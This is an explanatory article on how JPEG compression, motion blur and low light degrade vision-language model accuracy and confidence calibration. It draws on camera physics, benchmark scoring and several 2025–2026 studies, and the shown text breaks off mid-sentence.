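# How compression, motion blur and low light affect the accuracy of vision-language models

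## How a photograph is taken, degraded and read by a model

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. Many researchers call the same thing a multimodal large language model. People use VLMs to read labels and receipts from phone photographs, and engineers build them into document software, household robots and driving systems. The pictures in such uses are often worse than the ones in standard tests. Degradation means a loss of picture quality in capture, processing or transmission, and three kinds of it come up constantly: compression, which discards detail to make files smaller; motion blur, which comes from a camera or subject that moves during the exposure; and low light. (Pictures that an attacker has altered to fool a model are a different subject.)

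Studies of how compression, motion blur and low light affect accuracy seem to contradict each other. Low light often does the most harm, yet in some tests darkening a picture does almost none. Differences in how the tests degraded their pictures, and at which stage between the lens and the model, explain much of the contradiction.

### From light to file

A camera sensor is a grid of photodiodes, each of which converts photons into electric charge. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) describes what happens to the signal from there. One photodiode usually corresponds to one pixel. A coloured filter covers each photodiode, so each pixel records only one of red, green or blue. The numbers the sensor outputs, called raw data, are linear, meaning that twice the light gives twice the number. Motion blur occurs before any software runs, because a camera or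 subject that moves while the shutter is open spreads the light from one point of the scene over several photodiodes.

A dedicated chip, the image signal processor (ISP), then turns the raw data into an ordinary picture. It subtracts the small positive value that a sensor records even in total darkness and corrects for dead photodiodes. It fills in the two missing colours at every pixel from the neighbouring pixels, so two-thirds of the colour values in a photograph are interpolated. It removes the tint of the lighting, adjusts the tones and suppresses noise, in an order that varies between manufacturers. Too much noise suppression also removes fine detail and makes the picture look blurred.

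Gamma encoding and rounding come near the end of the process. Gamma encoding raises each linear value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power of roughly 1/2.2. This gives dark tones a larger share of the available numbers, which suits human eyes because they respond to ratios of light more than to differences. The sensor records 10 to 14 bits per pixel (1,024 to 16,384 levels), but the finished picture usually has only 8 to 10 bits per colour channel. With the common 8 bits, each red, green and blue value is rounded to a whole number from 0 to 255, which discards any finer differences. The camera compresses the picture last, when it saves the file in a format such as JPEG or HEIF (*FreqAdapt*, 2026), and an app can compress it again whenever it re-saves the picture.

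*Allegory of the Cave* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers train and test VLMs almost entirely on these finished pictures. The paper accepts that this is harmless for many everyday scenes. In dim or high-contrast scenes, though, the ISP may clip the highlights, squeeze the shadow tones together or smooth away faint strokes of lettering before the model receives the image, so some wrong answers originate in the camera's processing.

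A phone's small aperture collects about a hundredth as much light as a typical single-lens reflex camera, and phone makers compensate with software. HDR+, the system in Google's Nexus and Pixel phones, takes a burst of short exposures, then aligns and merges two to eight of them. Averaging frames of a still scene reduces noise by a factor of the square root of the number of frames. A phone photograph of a dim room may therefore not look dark, so a test that simply dims a good picture does not represent the cameras most people now carry.

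### From file to answer

A picture may be shrunk before the model processes it. Anthropic's *Vision* guide for developers gives a size limit for each model. A 3840×2160 photograph is reduced to 2576×1449 pixels for Claude 4.7 and later models, and to 1456×819 for earlier ones. OpenAI lets the developer choose the setting. GPT-6 Astra keeps most pictures at their original size by default, but the "high" setting reduces a 2048×2048 picture to 1600×1600. Neither company gives the model the file's metadata, which includes the exposure time and sensor gain recorded by the camera.

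Shrinking a photograph can make small print illegible, but it also shortens blur streaks. A streak 10 pixels long in the 3840-pixel-wide original is under 4 pixels long once the width is 1456. Shrinking also reduces noise, because each new pixel averages several old ones. If a researcher adds blur or noise to a picture that is already small, it therefore does more damage than the same nominal strength added to a large original before shrinking.

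Next, the image encoder cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, a typical open model with three parts: the image encoder, a small network that merges each 2×2 block of encoder outputs into one visual token, and a large language model. Its patches are 16 pixels on a side, so an 896×896 picture yields 784 visual tokens by the formula in *VTCBench* (2025). Google's Gemma 3 uses fewer tokens. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it cuts a picture of that size into 4,096 smaller patches and averages them into 256 tokens, each covering 56×56 pixels.

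In the earlier Qwen2.5-VL, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes, the visual tokens enter the language model's context just as text tokens do, and the model attends to both while it writes its answer. Qwen3-VL also feeds features from three depths of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model. The language model never processes the pixels themselves, so if the encoder's vectors have lost the difference between a 3 and an 8, it can only guess from what usually appears in that place. These guesses are often right, which makes the damage harder to measure, as the scoring below will show.

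### What a stop does to pixel values

Photographers measure differences in light in stops. One stop is a factor of two, so a picture taken with three stops less light received an eighth as much. *Photography and camera 101*, a chapter of an online textbook hosted at MIT, gives the number of stops as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of light. One stop is a difference of one exposure value (EV). An underexposed picture is dark because the sensor recorded too little light.

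Stops describe light, whereas a VLM receives gamma-encoded pixel values. To get from one to the other, take an encoded value x between 0 and 1 and follow the three steps that Park, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *DarkQA*, use to darken pictures for their low-light test:

1. Undo the gamma encoding to get back to linear light: x^2.2.
2. Remove E stops of light: 2^(−E) · x^2.2.
3. Encode again: (2^(−E) · x^2.2)^(1/2.2) = 2^(−E/2.2) · x.

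A loss of E stops multiplies every encoded pixel value, bright or dark, by 2^(−E/2.2). Conversely, multiplying encoded pixel values by k is equivalent to losing −2.2 · log₂(k) stops. Halving the values is equivalent to losing 2.2 stops, and cutting them to a tenth is equivalent to losing 7.3. Converting to stops makes tests with different brightness scales comparable. The conversion is rougher for real photographs because 2.2 only approximates the standard curve and each ISP applies its own tone adjustments.

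Park and colleagues darken their pictures by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops. The table shows how each reduction affects white, a mid-grey and the number of integer levels left in each colour channel. The last column is relevant to the discussion of noise that follows.

| Stops lost | Light left | White (255) becomes | Grey (128) becomes | Levels left per channel | Signal-to-noise ratio of a pixel that began with 6,400 photons |
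|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | all | 255 | 128 | 256 | 80 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 136 | 68 | 137 | 40 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 72 | 36 | 73 | 20 |
| 6 | 1/64 | 39 | 19 | 40 | 10 |
| 7.5 | 1/181 | 24 | 12 | 25 | 5.9 |
| 9 | 1/512 | 15 | 8 | 16 | 3.5 |

Darkening an image by nine stops maps about 17 neighbouring input values to each output value. A cupboard door at 110 and the wall behind it at 100 both become 6, so the edge between them disappears. Without gamma encoding, white would fall to 255/512, which is less than half a level, and the entire picture would round to black.

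Still, sixteen levels are enough to draw the outline of a sofa, provided that they are clean.

### Why darkness brings noise

Photographs are usually noisy because photons arrive at random moments. A pixel that collects N photons on average will collect more in some exposures and fewer in others, with a standard deviation of √N. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore N/√N = √N.

A pixel that collects 6,400 photons from a well-lit wall has a signal-to-noise ratio of 80. With six stops less light, it collects 100 photons and the ratio falls to 10. In general, losing E stops divides the ratio by 2^(E/2). According to *Noise, signal-to-noise ratio and dynamic range*, another chapter of the MIT textbook, a better sensor cannot remove this noise because it comes from the light itself.

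The camera's electronics also add noise, much of it a fixed amount per pixel regardless of the scene's brightness. If that fixed amount is equivalent to 5 photons, it barely changes the wall's signal-to-noise ratio of 80 in good light. Nine stops down, where only 12 or 13 photons are left, it cuts the ratio from 3.5 to about 2. Electronic noise and photon noise together are usually called sensor noise. Because a pixel value cannot go below zero, noise that would push it lower is cut off. The average of a very dark area therefore comes out too high, and software that smooths the area makes it too light.

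A photographer in a dim room can compensate in two main ways without adding light or opening the lens wider. A longer exposure collects more photons but risks motion blur. A higher gain (the ISO setting) brightens the picture but amplifies the noise along with the signal. Blur, noise and smearing from noise suppression therefore tend to occur together in real low-light pictures, although most experiments apply them one at a time.

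Many tests take a shortcut and darken a finished, well-lit picture by multiplying its pixels by a number below 1. This adds no noise, and the existing noise shrinks in proportion to the signal, so the ratio between them stays the same and the only new error comes from rounding. For six stops the factor is 0.151, and dividing by it recovers every original value to within about 3 levels out of 255. A photograph actually taken with six stops less light can look equally dark on a screen, but it has permanently lost much of the information. When it is brightened again, a nearly white patch that would have collected 6,400 photons per pixel at the original exposure scatters by about 12 levels on average, before counting noise from the electronics.

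The derivation above also shows that darkening in linear light, which sounds more physical, is equivalent to multiplying the finished pixels when no noise is added. Park and colleagues made two versions of each picture, one only darkened and one also given simulated sensor noise, to separate the effects of darkening and noise.

### How researchers score the damage

Most of the tests in this field ask multiple-choice questions and report accuracy, the percentage of right answers. The simplest measure of damage is the drop in percentage points: a model that goes from 80% on clean pictures to 72% on degraded ones has lost 8 points. (It has also lost a tenth of its right answers, and readers should check which of the two a paper reports.)

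A drop in points is hard to interpret without knowing how far accuracy could have fallen. One floor is the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 25% when every question has four options. The number of options varies in DarkQA, and Park and colleagues calculate a chance level of 33.35%, so a model that still gets a third of those questions right may be getting no information from the picture.

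The no-image baseline, a model's accuracy on the same questions without the picture, is a more informative floor than chance. It is often well above chance because models can guess many answers from the wording of the question and general knowledge. In *HumanVQA* (2026), a test with 960 items, models scored 57–94% with the picture and 49–60% without it. The questions in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) are much harder to guess, and six open models scored only about 1–9% without the picture. An accuracy of 50% on degraded pictures would therefore mean that a model had lost nearly all the benefit of the picture in the first test but could still see quite well in the second.

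The way the picture is withheld also matters. *HumanVQA* gave only the question and its options to models that can run without an image, and gave the others a uniform grey image. Park and colleagues gave their questions to two text-only language models, GPT-4 and LLaMA-3.1-8B. This shows how guessable the questions are, but the resulting score is less reliable to subtract from a different model's score.

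Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, combine clean accuracy, degraded accuracy and the no-image baseline into one figure:

share of image benefit lost = (clean accuracy − degraded accuracy) / (clean accuracy − no-image baseline)

This ratio is called Relative Corruption Error, and its denominator Visual Gain. At 100%, the model does no better with the degraded picture than with no picture, and above 100% it does worse.

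Their figures for Qwen3-VL-8B, a fairly small open model, show why it is useful to divide the points lost by the benefit of having pictures. On MMBench, a test that leans on perception, the model scored 90.2% with clean pictures and 42.0% without pictures, a benefit of 48.2 points. The most harmful of 133 degradation settings lowered its score by 30.2 points, or 63% of the benefit. On MMMU-Pro, which has harder, exam-like questions with ten options, it scored 35.2% with pictures and 23.8% without, a benefit of 11.4 points. The most harmful setting there lowered its score by only 9.0 points, but that was 79% of the benefit.

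The share of benefit lost is unstable when the benefit itself is small. On MMMU-Pro, seeing the picture raised the accuracy of the 4-billion-parameter version of the same model by 7.1 points. Each point of accuracy is therefore 14% of the benefit, and it corresponds to only about five of the 532 questions in the sample. Averaged over all 133 settings, this model's share of benefit lost was −6.8%, which is more likely to reflect sampling error than a slight improvement from degraded pictures.

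The practice of testing degradations at several severities goes back to ImageNet-C, a benchmark for image classifiers, the networks that name the main object in a photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The benchmark takes the validation pictures of ImageNet, a standard collection for object recognition, and uses algorithms to apply 15 kinds of corruption, including motion blur, JPEG compression and photon noise. Each corruption has five severities, because the same kind of noise can be harmless or ruinous depending on its strength. Hendrycks and Dietterich averaged each classifier's error over the severities and divided it by that of AlexNet, an older network, to adjust for some corruptions being harder than others. They also defined a "Relative CE", which divides a classifier's rise in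 error by AlexNet's rise in error. Saxena and colleagues use the same name for a different measure, which compares a model with the same model given no picture.

Later benchmarks also use severity levels but define them differently. Saxena and colleagues reuse many of the ImageNet-C corruptions and set their own low, middle and high strengths for each. Comparing a "high" in one test with a "5" in another therefore requires looking up the blur length, JPEG setting or brightness factor behind each. The brightness factor converts directly into stops.

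## Food photographs under six kinds of camera damage

Two small studies from July 2026 compared the effects of compression, motion blur and low light using food photographs. M M Asif Ferdous, an independent researcher, ran both on free cloud hardware. The first tested two open models of about two billion parameters each, Alibaba's Qwen2-VL-2B and Hugging Face's SmolVLM. The follow-up, *Bigger or Cheaper?* (Ferdous, 2026), tested the same Qwen model again, along with a compressed copy of it and a larger version. Both studies measured accuracy and checked whether a model's confidence fell when its accuracy did.

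Each study uses 100 photographs from Food101, a collection covering 101 dishes. The model picks the dish from four options, with the three wrong ones chosen at random from the other 100 dishes. A program damages every photograph in six ways, at three strengths each. It saves the picture as a JPEG at quality 30, 15 or 7. It imitates motion blur by averaging each pixel with its horizontal neighbours. For low light, it multiplies the brightness by 0.5, 0.3 or 0.15 and adds noise. The other three are glare (brightness multiplied by up to 3), a tilt of up to 20 degrees, and shrinking the picture to as little as 15% of its width before enlarging it. With the clean pictures, this makes 19 conditions and 1,900 answers per model.

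If the low-light factors apply to gamma-encoded pixels, they amount to losing about 2.2, 3.8 and 6 stops. The earlier study found these accuracies:

| Condition | Qwen2-VL-2B | SmolVLM |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| JPEG, quality 7 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Strongest motion blur | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Brightness × 0.5 (about 2.2 stops) | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Brightness × 0.3 (about 3.8 stops) | 0.92 | 0.92 |
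| Brightness × 0.15 (about 6 stops) | 0.22 | 0.42 |

Darkening the photographs by 2.2 stops had no effect on accuracy, and darkening them by 3.8 stops lowered it about as much as the strongest blur did. Accuracy then dropped sharply. At 6 stops, Qwen2-VL-2B got 22% of the pictures right, compared with 25% expected from random guessing. Because the answer options are random and the question contains no clues, 25% reasonably approximates the accuracy expected without an image. On that assumption, the darkest setting removed the whole benefit of having a picture for Qwen2-VL-2B and about three-quarters of it for SmolVLM. For Qwen2-VL-2B, JPEG compression at quality 7 removed 5% of the benefit, and the strongest blur removed 8%.

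This ranking depends on the settings. JPEG quality 7 is already near the bottom of a 100-point scale, so compression can't get much worse, but blur can. The strongest blur setting has a nominal radius of 7 pixels, which would make a streak about 15 pixels long. Food101 pictures measure at most 512 pixels on a side, so the streak covers about 3% of the width. An unsteady camera with a slow shutter speed can blur a picture much more than that.

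The task is also easy. Telling cheese plates from takoyaki takes colour and coarse texture, which survive blur and compression well. Hard comparisons are rare. For example, a photograph of pho has ramen among its wrong options only 3% of the time. The small losses from JPEG and blur are therefore weak evidence about tasks that need fine detail, such as reading a label. The collapse in the dark is more informative, because it happened even though the task needs only coarse information.

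### Two results for the same darkness

In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, Qwen2-VL-2B gets 60% of the darkest pictures right, compared with 22% in the earlier study, even though the model's full precision and the listed brightness factor of 0.15 are the same in both. Sampling error cannot explain the 38-point gap, because the 95% interval is 14% to 30% for the earlier figure and roughly 50% to 70% for a score of 60% with 100 pictures.

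Looser scoring in the follow-up cannot by itself explain the 38-point rise in accuracy on the darkest pictures. The earlier study took the model's answer from the text after the word "Answer:". The follow-up also accepts a bare reply such as "Beignets", so that models aren't marked wrong for ignoring the format. This change can only raise accuracy on the same replies, but accuracy fell outside the darkest condition. The average over the other 18 conditions was 96.4% in the earlier study and works out at about 92.1% in the follow-up. There were also too few bare replies to explain the rise. Bare replies never contain a confidence number, and about 99% of the full-precision model's replies in the follow-up included one. Allowing for rounding, at most 28 of the 1,900 replies could have been bare. Even if all 28 were correct answers to the darkest pictures, the looser rule would account for only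 28 of the 38 points.

The prompt does not explain the gap either, because Qwen2-VL-2B had the same prompt, word for word, in both studies. But the prompt may explain why SmolVLM did better than Qwen2-VL-2B in the dark while doing no better on clean pictures. Qwen2-VL-2B's prompt contains a sample reply with "pizza" as the answer and 85 as the confidence. A model that can make out nothing in a picture might copy the sample, and "pizza" is wrong for nearly every photograph. SmolVLM's prompt was shorter and had no sample reply. This is only a guess, but until someone checks it, comparing the two models at the darkest level is unsafe.

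Different photographs could account for the modest fall in the other conditions. The follow-up's program stops if its three models do not receive the same 100 pictures and options, but it does not check that these match the earlier study's. A new draw of 100 pictures can easily change average accuracy by four points, but it could not plausibly raise accuracy in one condition by 38 points while the others fall.

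The remaining possible cause is the noise. *Bigger or Cheaper?* describes low light as darkening plus noise and gives the brightness factors, but not the strength of the noise. At a factor of 0.15, pure white drops to level 38 out of 255. Noise with a spread of 10 levels, which would be a light grain on a bright picture, is then about a quarter of the remaining range. The order of the two steps matters just as much, because darkening after the noise shrinks the noise too. A small difference between two versions of the program could therefore change the results a lot, but only in low light. This is the most likely cause of the gap, but neither study's description of its method confirms it. Ferdous has released the code and individual predictions for both studies, so another researcher could settle the question by running both programs on the same pictures. For now, the estimated loss from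 six simulated stops of darkening ranges from two-fifths of this model's right answers to all the benefit of the picture.

### Confidence that does not fall with accuracy

A wrong answer does less harm if the model signals doubt, because an app can then ask a person or request a better picture. Ferdous compared two signals. Stated confidence is the number from 0 to 100 that the model writes when the prompt asks for one. Internal confidence is the average probability the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer:

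internal confidence = (1/T) · Σ p(token t | earlier tokens, picture and question), summed over the T tokens of the answer

The sum leaves out the tokens of the stated number, since otherwise one signal would leak into the other.

Two measures assess a model's confidence signal. Error-detection AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect signal and 0.5 for a useless one. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures how closely confidence matches accuracy. It groups answers into bins by confidence, then averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. If a model is right on 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9, the gap for that bin is 0.2.

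In the earlier study, Qwen2-VL-2B's stated confidence averaged between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition. It was still 0.87 on the darkest pictures, where accuracy was 0.22. The AUROC of stated confidence was near 0.5, which is chance, in many conditions. Internal confidence had a much higher AUROC, between 0.82 and 0.99, except at the darkest level, where it dropped to 0.62 with a 95% interval of 0.48 to 0.75, which includes chance.

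The internal signal failed on the darkest pictures, which produced more than half of Qwen2-VL-2B's errors (78 of about 143, in 1,900 answers). The high scores in other conditions are based on very few wrong answers. The clean pictures and the JPEGs at quality 30 each produced one error, so the AUROC there only measures where that one answer ranked among a hundred. Stated confidence's scores of 0.49 in one of these conditions and 1.00 in the other therefore mean little.

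Across three different prompts, SmolVLM stated a usable confidence in only one of fifteen attempts. Its accuracy fell from 0.97 on clean pictures to 0.42 on the darkest, while its internal confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.84. Its AUROC on the darkest pictures was 0.54.

Could a simple correction repair the stated numbers? Temperature scaling is the usual candidate. It stretches or squeezes all confidences with a single parameter T, which an engineer fits on examples with known answers. For a single probability p, the formula is

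p′ = p^(1/T) / (p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T))

The earlier study fitted a temperature of T = 0.5 on clean pictures, where the model was slightly underconfident. A stated confidence of 0.90 then becomes 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01) = 0.988, almost exactly the clean accuracy, and the calibration error on clean pictures falls from 0.090 to 0.002. On dark pictures, where accuracy is 0.22, the same formula raises confidence from 0.87 to 0.98, and calibration error rises from 0.650 to 0.756. The correction raises confidence, which helps only on good pictures. Temperature scaling also keeps all answers in the same order of confidence, so it cannot improve AUROC.

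A model can have a low calibration error even when its confidence barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Bigger or Cheaper?*, the stated confidence of the full-precision 2B model has a calibration error of 0.011, better than the 0.053 of its internal confidence. Yet stated confidence has an average AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.95 for internal confidence. A model that writes "90" under every answer and is right 90% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence can't be used to tell which answers are wrong. Ferdous therefore prefers AUROC, which is the right measure for deciding when to withhold an answer.

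Earlier and larger models were also overconfident on damaged pictures. In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, leading models of 2023 and 2024, to state their confidence when answering questions about pictures with noise, defocus blur or JPEG damage. Accuracy fell as the damage grew, but confidence did not fall as much, so calibration error rose. The question sets were small (36 easy questions, 29 hard ones and 13 counting tasks) because the researchers checked all 3,700-odd answers by hand. They had no access to these commercial models' token probabilities, so they could not test whether internal confidence would have done better.

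Kim and Moon (2026) made a much broader comparison in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, covering 27 open models and six recent commercial ones. They averaged the probability each model gave its own answers over just five questions of the same kind. For 23 of 26 open models, this average helped to show which kinds of question were harder for that model than for other models. The confidence that models stated right after each answer helped little with this. Kim and Moon also showed models examples of blurred pictures and asked them to predict their accuracy in advance. Of 25 models, 24 predicted a fall in accuracy, and 23 predicted a larger fall than occurred. The same kind of model can therefore underestimate its accuracy on blurred pictures in general and still be overconfident in its answer about a particular one.

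One reason may be that the model's stated confidence depends only loosely on how it interpreted the picture. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested this in Qwen3-VL-8B, which wrote an analysis before giving separate confidence scores for vision and reasoning. When the researchers varied parts of that analysis, the distribution of vision scores hardly changed in about 64–73% of cases. Training intended to improve calibration raised the share to 70–79%.

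### A larger model and a 4-bit one

A 4-bit model stores each weight in 4 bits instead of the usual 16. This reduction in precision, called quantization, lets a larger model fit on the same graphics card. *Bigger or Cheaper?* compares three versions of Qwen2-VL that all fit on a card with 16 GB of memory. The figures are averages over the 19 conditions, except in the row for the darkest pictures.

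| | 2B, full precision | 2B, 4-bit | 7B, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.935 |
| Accuracy on the darkest pictures | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Replies with a stated confidence | 99% | 64% | 100% |
| AUROC, stated confidence | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| AUROC, internal confidence | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Between the two 4-bit models, going from 2 to 7 billion parameters helps most on the worst pictures. It adds 21 points on the darkest pictures, 13 points each under the strongest glare and the strongest JPEG compression, and at most 5 in the remaining conditions. So pictures at 0.15 brightness still hold enough information to name most of the dishes, but the smaller model fails to use it. This is evidence against treating such pictures as blank, at least with whatever noise the follow-up added.

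Quantization barely changes the 2B model's accuracy but degrades its internal confidence. The 4-bit copy also does not follow the requested format in about a third of its replies. A developer who compares only accuracy before and after quantization would miss both effects.

*The Art of Saying "Maybe"* (Azad, Hossain, Shanto and colleagues, 2026) also found consistently better uncertainty estimates in larger vision-language models. The evidence on quantization is more mixed. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested small text-only models and found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model's calibration error rose from 0.18 at 8 bits to 0.33 at 4 bits, because accuracy fell and confidence did not. At 1.7 billion parameters, the error rose only from 0.24 to 0.28. *Less Precise Can Be More Reliable*, which draws on more than 700,000 evaluations, found that quantization often improves both calibration and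 tolerance of noise, but it studied models that match pictures to text, not models that write answers.

The follow-up did not test a 7B model at full precision, so it cannot show whether quantization also harms the larger model. Its advice to use memory for more parameters before higher precision is sound for the three versions of Qwen2-VL it tested. It covered only one model family at two sizes, so the advice is no more than a reasonable first guess for other models.

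### A fixed threshold against a brightness check

An app might answer only when the model's internal confidence is above a cutoff, and otherwise pass the question to a person. Its developers cannot choose a new cutoff for every kind of damage, because they do not know what the next picture will look like. Ferdous therefore set the cutoff on clean pictures, at the level where the model answers 90% of them, and applied the same cutoff to the damaged ones.

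With the 7B model, the app answers 39% of the darkest pictures and gets all of them right. If the model had to answer every time, it would name the dish correctly in 80 out of 100 such pictures. The cutoff withholds all 20 wrong answers, but also 41 correct ones, about half of the correct total. Under the strongest glare, the app answers 44% of pictures, again with no errors. The 4-bit 2B model is less safe. Out of 100 pictures, it answers 48 of the darkest and gets 6 of those wrong, and under the strongest glare it answers 65 and gets 12 wrong.

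Even so, Ferdous concludes that no configuration is reliable in severe low light, and recommends checking each picture's quality before the model receives it. The perfect score doesn't contradict this, because 39 correct answers in a row are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 7%. The 7B model's AUROC on the darkest pictures is 0.89, with an interval that reaches down to 0.80, so some wrong answers have higher confidence than some right ones. In this sample, all the wrong answers happened to fall below the cutoff.

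A more serious worry is that confidence may not fall as the picture gets worse, and a cutoff works only if it does. In the follow-up it did fall, but the models could still name most of the dishes. In the earlier study, accuracy was at or near chance, and internal confidence hardly changed. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) found a similar pattern with fog. They added simulated fog to 1,000 everyday scenes and asked five small models to identify the object inside a red box. When visibility was under two metres, four of the models scored at chance with an average internal confidence between 0.68 and 0.84. The fifth was underconfident throughout, but its internal confidence did follow its accuracy. Internal confidence may be a good guide to accuracy while a picture is partly legible and a bad one once almost nothing is visible, when the model falls back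 on whatever answer seems likely without the picture. If so, the 7B model's cutoff could start to let errors through in photographs a stop or two darker than those tested so far.

The advice is good, but a brightness check is crude on its own. A rule that rejects every picture as dark as the darkest level here would discard 80 correct answers in 100 from the 7B model. It would also pass a photograph that a phone has brightened in software, however noisy the result, and it might reject a night scene where only a lit sign matters. The check is most useful for prompting the user to turn on a lamp or retake the picture, which takes little effort and can recover information that no cutoff can. A confidence threshold can then handle the pictures that nobody can retake. Ferdous recommends the combination without testing it, and the pictures in both studies are synthetic, with no motion blur in the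 dark ones and no processing by a phone.

### Giving the model a way to decline

Ferdous's questions force a choice among four dishes, so they cannot show whether a model would decline if allowed. Models sometimes decline without being told they can. Borszukovszki and colleagues found that GPT-4V refused more often than its two rivals on heavily defocused pictures, and it also had the best calibration. The models had more trouble recognising noise as damage, and in some replies they mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting. Since the researchers left refusals out of the accuracy figures, a model could improve its score by refusing the hardest pictures, though refusing them is arguably the right response.

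Explicitly inviting models to abstain when unsure can make them much more reliable. Wang and Nalisnick (2026), in *Are Vision Language Models Robust to Classic Uncertainty Challenges?*, report near-perfect reliability in several settings with such a prompt. The preprint, *Are vision language models robust to uncertain inputs?* (2025), describes a test in which six models sorted 1,000 photographs into ten categories, such as cat, ship and truck, under increasing noise, defocus blur and pixelation. The prompt included a line telling them to return "unknown" if they found a picture very ambiguous. As the damage grew, the models rejected more pictures, and their accuracy on the rest stayed far higher than without that line.

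How well this works depends on the rest of the prompt. When Wang and Nalisnick asked for only the answer, without reasoning, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2 rejected few pictures and gained almost nothing. They began to reject ambiguous pictures when told to describe the picture first. Ferdous's studies use the Qwen2-VL family and a two-line reply format that leaves no room for a description, so adding an "unknown" option to that prompt would probably do little. The newer Qwen2.5 models and GPT-4o-mini were much less sensitive to the wording. Abstention also failed on galaxy photographs, where the models lacked the expertise to recognize ambiguous shapes.

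Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, found less encouraging results on harder material. They tested three leading models on 2,079 questions, and the models rarely abstained under ordinary prompts. The models tended to abstain when a picture or text was missing, but they tried to work out an answer when the evidence was only degraded. The researchers conclude that models need training in abstention more than better prompts. This is compatible with the earlier result if abstaining is harder when a model can piece together a plausible answer from several clues than when it only has to decide between "cat" and "truck".

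Wording also mattered in the fog. Fauzan and Surya added a fifth option to the question, "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". The models switched to it slightly before they had lost half of their advantage over guessing, while most models' confidence was still high. When the option was a plain "I don't know", one model switched too late, after visibility had dropped by about another third. The option that gave the reason therefore signalled the loss of accuracy in time, which neither confidence signal did, and it needs no access to token probabilities.

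Some models answer questions about images they have not been given. *OneScene-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning across several views of a scene, gave models its questions without the images. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused. Gemma-4-31B refused 293 of 300 spatial reasoning questions but only 21 of 700 counting questions. A developer who relies on abstention therefore has to test it on the specific model and kind of question. Dark pictures in particular need testing, because Wang and Nalisnick tested noise, blur and pixelation, and Fauzan and Surya tested fog and water.

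## A test of 49 distortions in which darkening does little harm

Six stops of darkening, with some noise added, left one small model guessing at food photographs. VLM-RobustBench, a much larger test, darkens pictures by more than seven stops and finds only a small loss of accuracy. In it, Saxena and colleagues apply 49 distortions to the pictures in the perception test MMBench and the exam-like MMMU-Pro. Forty-two of the distortions come in low, middle and high strengths, and the other seven, such as turning the picture upside down, have only one, which makes 133 settings. The models answer a fifth of each question set, or 869 questions from MMBench and 532 from MMMU-Pro.

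The version presented at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, covers 15 models from five families, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. An earlier preprint reports the same main results for 11 open models with 4 to 30 billion parameters, and its appendix breaks them down by distortion. Unless stated otherwise, the averages below are for the nine of those models that answer directly with a letter.

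The appendix gives these losses on MMBench, in percentage points, for two of the families, Qwen3-VL and Shanghai AI Laboratory's InternVL3.5. A dash marks a combination that the family tables omit.

| Distortion | Settings (low / middle / high) | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | quality 80 / 50 / 20 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.2 / 0.3 / 0.6 |
| Motion blur | 5 / 9 / 15 pixels | – | 0.7 / 3.1 / 7.3 |
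| Brightness | × 0.7 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.2 / 4.0 | – |
| Photon noise | scale 25 / 10 / 5 | 0.6 / 2.2 / 5.1 | 3.3 / 6.0 / 12.4 |
| Glass blur | smoothing 0.5 / 0.9 / 1.3 | 7.0 / 5.6 / 4.1 | 9.8 / 8.3 / 7.1 |
| Upsampling | × 1.5 / 3 / 6 | 2.3 / 13.1 / 28.7 | 3.8 / 17.6 / 30.6 |

The 4.0-point loss for the darkest setting is probably too high. Another table in the appendix counts the questions that a model answered correctly with the clean picture but incorrectly with the damaged one. For the three Qwen models, these make up about 3.1% of all questions at that setting, and accuracy can't fall by more than that share. Across all nine models the share is 4.2%, so the strongest darkening lowers accuracy by at most 4.2 points on average. By comparison, the mildest glass blur lowers it by 8.1 points on average, and the strongest upsampling by up to 34.

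The JPEG and motion blur results are close to those of the food studies, but the results for darkness are far apart. JPEG compression at quality 20 barely lowers accuracy here, and accuracy on the food photographs also barely fell at quality 15, though it slipped at quality 7. A blur of 15 pixels lowers InternVL3.5's accuracy by about 7 points, compared with 3 to 6 in the first food study.

### Why the same darkness gives different results

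If the benchmark's brightness factors multiply finished pixel values, they amount to losing 1.1, 3.8 and 7.3 stops. The darkest setting is then past the point where accuracy collapsed in the first of the two food studies, Ferdous (2026), *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, which found drops of 55 points or more at about 6 stops. The middle setting, a factor of 0.3, is the same in both tests. It lowered the two food models' accuracy by 7 and 5 points, but on MMBench average accuracy rose by one or two tenths of a point.

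A second way of darkening in the benchmark gives a similar picture. It raises each pixel value x, on a scale from 0 to 1, to a power γ of 1.3, 2 or 3. White stays white, so this has no single equivalent in stops. By the earlier conversion, a pixel loses

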